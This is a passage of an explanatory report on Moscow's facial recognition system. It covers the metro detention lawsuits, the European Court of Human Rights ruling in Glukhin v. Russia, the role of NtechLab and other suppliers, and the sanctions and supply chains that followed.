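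With OVD-Info's help, detainees had filed 18 lawsuits against the use of Sfera by the end of 2022, all over preventive detentions. They asked the courts to rule that the use of the system and the detentions that followed were unlawful. As of August 2023, courts of first instance had ruled against the detainees in every case OVD-Info knew of.

The city's transport department refused to tell the court the legal status of people on Sfera's lists. It argued that the lawsuit was really an attempt to obtain, and possibly disclose, information about the technical tools of transport security. This argument is weak, because a judge can ask why a person was on a list, and on whose orders, without learning how the cameras work.

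The Moscow City Court's argument that the city's footage contains no names does not fit the metro cases either, because officers testified that an operator had alerted them to a particular person on a list.

### Glukhin v. Russia

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on Moscow's use of facial recognition on 4 July 2023. *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, by Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, describes the ruling as the first on whether the technology is compatible with human rights.

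On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin protested in the metro by carrying a cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The next day the metro's anti-extremism police found pictures of the protest on Telegram, and by 26 August they had Glukhin's name and home address. They went to his home at about 10 a.m. on 30 August, but he was out. An hour later, police arrested him at a metro station. According to Glukhin, they told him that the metro's facial recognition cameras had identified him.

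Russian law allows a person to protest alone without notifying the authorities, unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court ruled that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop, and fined Glukhin 20,000 rubles, then about 283 euros. On appeal, the Moscow City Court held that the peaceful nature of his protest was irrelevant.

No police document mentioned facial recognition, but the Strasbourg judges accepted that police had used it twice, first to identify Glukhin as the man shown on Telegram and then to find him in the metro. The first finding rested mainly on the speed of the identification, which the government did not explain. The second rested on Glukhin's account of what police told him and on the decree on metro cameras that the government had cited. This evidence is weaker, since officers who already knew his face and address might have found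 him in some other way. The government also told the Court that he was not on any wanted list. But if the judges had required a document, a state could have defeated any such complaint by keeping no records.

#### Privacy and free expression

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". Glukhin argued that the police had no legal basis, because the Russian law on investigative activities covers only crimes and his offence was administrative. The Court agreed that this law could not justify the measures, but found a sufficient basis in the Police Act, the Code of Administrative Offences and the metro decree.

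The court had "strong doubts", however, about the quality of these laws. They allowed the processing of biometric data in connection with any court proceedings, however minor the offence, and did not limit the purposes for which police could use facial recognition or the people they could target. The government could not point to any rules on authorisation, supervision or remedies. The same gaps leave the people on Sfera's list with no clear way to challenge their inclusion.

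The Court decided the case on necessity. It considered facial recognition particularly intrusive and held that live use requires the highest level of justification. The data also revealed Glukhin's political opinions, which receive extra protection. His offence was minor and involved no violence, damage or danger to transport. The judges concluded that using the technology on him met no "pressing social need" and was "incompatible with the ideals and values of a democratic society". They added that such use could discourage others from protesting.

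Under Article 10, which protects freedom of expression, the Court found the arrest and conviction themselves unjustified. The law gave no criteria for recognising a "quickly (de)assembled object", so Glukhin could hardly have known that his cardboard figure was one. The arrest and conviction would have been unjustified even under a clear law, because he had protested peacefully and disrupted nothing, and the Russian courts had considered only whether he had broken the notification rule.

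The judges unanimously found both violations. They awarded Glukhin 9,800 euros in damages, less than the 15,000 he had asked for, and 6,400 euros for costs. They did not rule on his complaint that his trial in Russia had been unfair because it had no prosecutor.

By this reasoning, the metro detentions of 2022 would be even harder to justify, because Masri's interviewees faced no charge, whereas the Russian courts held that Glukhin had broken a rule.

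#### What the judgment left open

The Court ruled only on what police had done to Glukhin and expressly declined to decide whether police may use facial recognition in general. It accepted that fighting organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern methods of identification.

Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, criticises this restraint. Civil rights groups want a complete ban on live facial recognition, and Cocito argues that the Court's silence may even imply that human rights law does not require one. Cocito notes that a live system processes the face of everybody who passes, not just those whom police are looking for. The Court did not address those other passengers, although a metro gate scans far more of them than suspects. Its narrow approach is normal for a court deciding an individual complaint, but it means a government with detailed rules and a serious crime to investigate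 could still defend live facial recognition in Strasbourg.

The judgment has had little practical effect in Russia. The government stopped communicating with the Court in March 2022, and Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention on 16 September 2022. It remains bound by rulings on events before that date but refuses to comply with them, according to OVD-Info. Glukhin still appears to be the only Strasbourg judgment on Moscow's facial recognition.

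The people police stopped in the metro on the three holidays, at least 121 of the 141 cases, could still complain to Strasbourg after trying the Russian courts. The man detained at Krasnye Vorota on 30 September could not, because the cut-off date had passed two weeks earlier. OVD-Info has said it will take cases like his to United Nations bodies.

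## NtechLab's part in the system, its answers and the sanctions

The European Court of Human Rights and the United Nations bodies hear complaints against states, not against the companies that supply them. NtechLab is the best known of Moscow's suppliers. Artem Kukharenko, a graduate of Moscow State University, founded it with the businessman Alexander Kabakov.

### From an app to city cameras

NtechLab became famous in February 2016 with FindFace, an app that matched a photograph of a stranger with profiles on VKontakte, the Russian equivalent of Facebook. People downloaded it 500,000 times within two months, according to WIRED's *Inside Safe City, Moscow's AI Surveillance Dystopia* (2023). The company promoted it as a way to meet people, but some users exposed the identities of pornography actresses with it. *Kremlin Leaks* (Carlson, Laine and colleagues, 2024) quotes a promotional video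 from the time in which Kukharenko was already talking about an algorithm for surveillance cameras. In 2018 NtechLab stopped offering searches of VKontakte profiles and concentrated on business and government customers.

NtechLab's software did well in international tests. In 2015 it won MegaFace, a University of Washington contest in finding one face among a million. Masri reported that it also won two prizes worth $25,000 in a 2017 contest run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, and a second prize of $15,000 in 2019. All four companies that have supplied Moscow also took part in tests by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST told Masri that taking part does not mean it approves of a company's business, and IARPA said that its contests serve "market analysis". The results show that NtechLab's algorithm was among the best of the late 2010s. They are a poor guide to its rank today,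 because Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the accuracy gaps between vendors have narrowed.

The state corporation Rostec acquired a minority stake in NtechLab in 2018 and had given it up by early 2023. NtechLab's Cypriot parent company has eight shareholders, as Carlson and colleagues found in the country's registry. Alexander Nazarov, who ran Rostec's investment arm until December 2022, owns one of these shareholders. The government of Abu Dhabi ultimately owns another, and the real owners of two more are unclear. Nazarov may be holding his shares on Rostec's behalf, but the registry does not show this. Rostec has continued to present NtechLab's system as its own.

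Kabakov left Russia in December 2021 and Kukharenko in February 2022, and both gave up their roles in the company. They told Reuters they had disagreed with management and investors over projects in Russia, and had wanted to end the Russian operations and move the company abroad, according to Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters*. People familiar with the discussions gave WIRED a similar account, saying that investors had resisted a move because government contracts were plentiful. But NtechLab had been supplying the city since 2017, and police began tracing Navalny's supporters months before either founder left.

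### Whose software runs where

NtechLab's role in the street camera system is well documented up to 2022. In early 2020, a year before the pro-Navalny protests, the company disclosed that it was receiving at least $3.2 million for deploying its software across Moscow, according to an article on Predictive Analytics World.

The strongest evidence of NtechLab's role comes from four contracts that Elektronnaya Moskva, a company under the mayor's office, awarded without a competition and published in 2022. The BBC Russian Service found them, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *BBC Russian Service uncovers algorithms used in Moscow's facial recognition system* summarises its report. The contracts cover two years of support and maintenance for the city's video analysis, for about 800 million rubles ($13.4 million). They list NtechLab's FindFace, VisionLabs' Luna Platform, Tevian's FaceSDK, and Kipod, from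 the Belarusian company Synesis. They show which software the city used, but the money may have reached the developers through an intermediary.

DIT told the BBC that all four algorithms process every video stream at the same time and that a "special formula", which it did not disclose, combines their results. Suppose the formula were a plain average with a threshold of 0.72, and the algorithms scored a pair of faces at 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. The average would be 0.75, so the system would report a match. Without the algorithm that gave 0.9, the average would fall to 0.7 and the system would not report a match. Every supplier's algorithm therefore contributes to every result, and an outsider cannot tell which score was decisive. If the city already worked this way in early 2021, the 77.87% in Dmitry Ivanov's case file could be a combined score.

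According to the BBC, the system started with three algorithms, and Kipod was added later. NtechLab's algorithm was part of the system from 2017, and the 2022 contracts show that it was still in use, so it was almost certainly processing street footage during the 2021 protests. Whether it helped police find any particular protester is unknown, because the case files rarely include an algorithm's name. Carlson and colleagues state that the security services used NtechLab's technology to arrest people who attended pro-Navalny demonstrations across Russia in 2021, but they cite no document that shows this.

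The evidence on the metro is weaker. A city press release from 2021 names NtechLab, Tevian and VisionLabs as the developers of the metro's algorithms. In December 2022 the transport department stated that Sfera uses VisionLabs technology. Masri could not determine what other technology it uses. Synesis may also be a supplier, since its website had a page about its work for the metro when the BBC looked in 2022.

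| Company and product | City cameras | Metro | Answer to Reuters in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NtechLab, FindFace | In the 2022 contracts | In the 2021 press release | Out of the metro as of 2022; no detail on the rest of the city |
| VisionLabs, Luna Platform | In the 2022 contracts | In the 2021 press release; tied to Sfera in December 2022 | In the city system since 2018; aware only of Face Pay in the metro |
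| Tevian, FaceSDK | In the 2022 contracts | In the 2021 press release | None |
| Synesis, Kipod | In the 2022 contracts | Page on its own website | None; had earlier called the sanctions against it "unfounded" |

### NtechLab's answers

An NtechLab spokesman told Masri that as of 2022 the Moscow metro no longer used the company's technology. He declined to give details of its use in the rest of the capital, citing a non-disclosure agreement. He added that customers manage the software themselves.

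The statement about the metro matters most for the preventive detentions of 2022. If the metro had stopped using NtechLab's software by the start of that year, the software had no part in them. But the spokesman gave no month, and police made most of these detentions between May and September. His answer also implies that the metro had used the software earlier. Police stopped Georgy Malets and Vladimir Zalishchak there in January and February 2021, when NtechLab was probably one of the suppliers. The answer does not cover the street footage that police used after the 2021 protests.

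NtechLab may well be bound by a non-disclosure agreement, which would explain its silence about the street cameras, but its basic role in the system is clear from the published contracts. The company has also been willing to discuss Moscow when the news was good. It disclosed its earnings from the city in 2020, and in 2024 it was still advertising its part in the 2018 World Cup.

The point about customers is plausible, since DIT and the police operate the system. NtechLab also told WIRED that it complies with local law and has no access to customers' data or video streams. So it probably could not see individual searches.

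NtechLab could still know what the police were doing, since Russian and foreign media had covered the detentions in detail. Former employees told WIRED that company meetings repeatedly discussed the ethics of the technology as arrests of activists and politicians mounted. Some staff resisted its use at rallies, but management concluded that it was good on balance, even if police occasionally arrested a dissenter because of it. These employees are anonymous, but their account does not flatter them, and one said that "we shouldn't have done it". The company's public tone was different. In October 2021, six months after the April protest, its then chief executive Andrei Telenkov gave a talk in Sorrento, Italy. He listed preventing crime, helping the elderly and finding missing children among the possible uses but did not mention protesters, according to Carlson and colleagues.

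How a supplier should act in this position is partly a matter of judgment, but the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights ask companies to reduce the risk that others use their products for abuses. Klara Polackova Van der Ploeg, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, told Masri that companies should learn what customers do with their products and use their leverage to prevent violations. She was talking about the American chip makers whose products the developers had used. The standard fits NtechLab better, because it sold software made for finding people to a government that was using such software against protesters.

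NtechLab had some leverage, because software of this kind needs support and updates. It could have asked for an outside check of the search logs or refused to keep supporting the system. NtechLab mentioned neither step in its answers to Reuters or WIRED. Staying was not justified by the presence of three other algorithms, even though the company could reasonably argue that they would have made its departure hardly noticeable to the city, since each of the four suppliers could say the same.

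### What the other suppliers answered

VisionLabs was more open than NtechLab about street surveillance but less convincing about the metro. Its executive Anton Nazarkin told Masri that the city had used the company's algorithm since the 2018 World Cup, through a third party he would not name. He said the only use he knew of in the metro was Face Pay, the voluntary payment service. The transport department's press release contradicts this, unless VisionLabs did not know how its customer was using the software. That is possible if an intermediary handled the sale, but the department had publicly named the company by then.

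Tevian, founded by staff at Moscow State University, did not respond to Reuters. Synesis has called the accusation that Belarusian authorities used Kipod to track activists "absurd". Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation wants governments to sanction the founders and chief executives of NtechLab, VisionLabs and Tevian. None of the three companies responded to questions about this.

### The European Union's listing

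The EU put NtechLab on its human rights sanctions list on 20 July 2023. The legal text, the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1495* (2023), accuses NtechLab of giving "technical or material support" to serious abuses in Russia. Among these it counts arbitrary arrests and detentions, and breaches of the freedoms of assembly and association.

According to the Council, NtechLab worked with DIT on developing Moscow's facial recognition system, and data from the system go to the Moscow police. The Council says the police used the system to monitor and arbitrarily detain journalists and opposition activists, and to track down men avoiding the draft. It did not need to show that FindFace had identified any particular person, and the listing cites no individual case. The listing is therefore consistent with the evidence on NtechLab's role but adds little to it.

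The Council listed DIT and the Moscow police, which used the system, as responsible for the violations themselves. It listed NtechLab, Tevian and Elektronnaya Moskva, which helped to build the system, for support. Elektronnaya Moskva had organised the software tenders. Synesis had been under EU sanctions since December 2020 over Belarus. The 2023 regulation omits VisionLabs without giving a reason, although the transport department had linked the company to Sfera seven months earlier.

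EU companies may not provide services or money to anyone on the sanctions list. On 1 December 2026 the Council renewed the sanctions framework for five years and kept all existing listings until 8 December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Human Rights* (2026). NtechLab therefore remains under EU sanctions at least until then, unless the Council removes it earlier.

### The United States and other countries

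The United States acted later, through export controls. On 11 December 2024 the Commerce Department added NtechLab and Tevian to its Entity List. Companies now need a licence to send either of them any item covered by US export rules, and the department will normally refuse it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2024) justifies the listing by stating that the Russian government uses the two companies' products "to track and target peaceful protesters and activists". This goes further than the EU's wording, which concerns the system as a whole. A listing requires "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, but the notice does not disclose them.

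NtechLab's Entity List entry does not freeze its assets or ban all dealings with it. The US Treasury's main sanctions list does both, but NtechLab was not on it as of April 2026, according to Base's *Ntechlab* (2026), a page that compiles official lists. News reports often describe NtechLab as under US sanctions, which is therefore only loosely true.

Canada and Monaco also have the company on their sanctions lists. Canada's government has separately described Moscow's facial recognition as a means of arbitrary arrest and detention, in the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Special Economic Measures (Russia) Regulations* (2025). France and Belgium list the company too, but the EU's sanctions already apply there. Base shows no British or Swiss listing.

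### American chips

Facial recognition developers use graphics processors, chips that can do many calculations at once, to train their networks and compare faces quickly. Masri found that Nvidia's website showed NtechLab and VisionLabs had used its processors. A document that was on Intel's website until at least October 2022 described how Synesis used Intel processors to improve Kipod "for law enforcement". Nvidia said it had worked with NtechLab and VisionLabs only briefly, before February 2022. Both chip makers said they stopped shipping to Russia after the invasion.

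Nvidia and Intel chips kept arriving in Russia through third parties. Russian customs records show at least 129 shipments of Nvidia products between April and October 2022, at least 57 of which contained graphics processors. Masri's report does not link these shipments to NtechLab, and Reuters did not suggest that Nvidia or Intel had broken any sanctions. Chips the developers had already bought would also have kept working. Export controls could therefore make it harder for NtechLab to expand or to train new models, but could not shut down the system Moscow already had.

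### Training data from gig workers

NtechLab and Tevian also relied on workers abroad. In March 2024 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* reported that workers in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh had done tasks for the two companies on Toloka, a platform that pays a few cents each for small online jobs. Some sent in photographs of their own faces, while others drew boxes around people or labelled what a person was doing in a short clip. One task offered $0.50 for five photographs and asked for people of "Afro, Latino [or] Asian" heritage. Recognition software generally makes more mistakes on non-white faces because the available training pictures are mostly of white people. Workers could often see the company's name but learned little about the purpose of the tasks.

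Toloka then belonged to the Dutch parent of the Russian technology company Yandex, so work for NtechLab after July 2023 could have broken EU sanctions. The Bureau found two screen recordings of one NtechLab task, which users had uploaded in September 2023. One briefly shows headlines from 4 September, so the task was probably online after the sanctions listing. The evidence for Tevian is weaker because it is a screenshot from December 2023 that may have been old. Toloka replied that both developers had contracts only with its Russian subsidiary, that the amount of work was immaterial, and that its EU entities had never served them or taken their money. EU authorities would have to decide whether that arrangement was lawful. NtechLab's supply of labour continued with little interruption because Yandex had set up a separate Russian platform. Yandex confirmed in March 2024 that it was still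 working with NtechLab.

### Business since the sanctions

Sanctions have not stopped NtechLab from growing inside Russia, though most of the evidence for this growth comes from the company and its customers. It reported a 35 percent rise in revenue for 2022. In October 2023 its chief executive claimed that its system worked in 60 Russian regions, up from five in 2021. Two months earlier Rostec's head, Sergey Chemezov, had said it worked in about 40 cities. Chemezov also told President Putin that "every camera" had NtechLab's facial recognition. This was plainly an exaggeration, since only about a third of Moscow's cameras were connected to any recognition software the following year.

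The presidential administration was also planning to become a customer. Budget documents obtained by the Estonian outlet Delfi, the latest from December 2023, provide for an NtechLab licence at more than 80 million rubles a year, according to Carlson and colleagues. The licence was for a platform to analyse video streams, with a budget of at least 11.2 billion rubles for 2024 to 2026. One stated purpose was to check individuals for "destructive and/or disloyal behavior". The documents show only a plan to buy, and NtechLab may never have seen that description. But they make it harder to treat political surveillance as an accidental misuse of a crime-fighting tool, because the administration included it as a purpose in its budget.

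In July 2025 NtechLab said it had successfully tested a security system at one of Moscow's four airports, which it did not name, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Airports to Begin Rollout of AI-Powered Security Systems* (2025). It described using the system to spot people on the tarmac, attempts to get around checkpoints and badly parked vehicles, but not to recognise faces. In September 2026 it announced a project for streets and parks in Tyva, a republic in southern Siberia, according to CNews' *Нейросеть NtechLab сделает улицы и парки Республики Тыва безопаснее* (2026).

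The most detailed figures come from Novosibirsk, where the project includes 5,000 cameras. The region's digital minister credited NtechLab's system with helping police detain almost 3,000 offenders in 2025, three times as many as in 2024, and about 4,000 in the first ten months of 2026. The system has also helped find more than 260 missing children since April 2025, according to ComNews' *Искусственный интеллект NtechLab помог найти более 8 тысяч преступников в Новосибирской области* (2026). The article is promotional and does not list detentions by offence or count false alerts. It gives the accuracy as more than 99.9 percent without explaining what that measures, so the number of false alerts cannot be estimated from it.

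The same article lists other regions where NtechLab's facial recognition is in use, including Nizhny Novgorod, Samara, Krasnodar and the North Caucasus. Moscow is not on the list, but the list is not meant to be complete, so the omission does not show that the city has dropped FindFace. The contracts that named FindFace ran for two years from 2022, and it is not publicly known whether the city still uses it.
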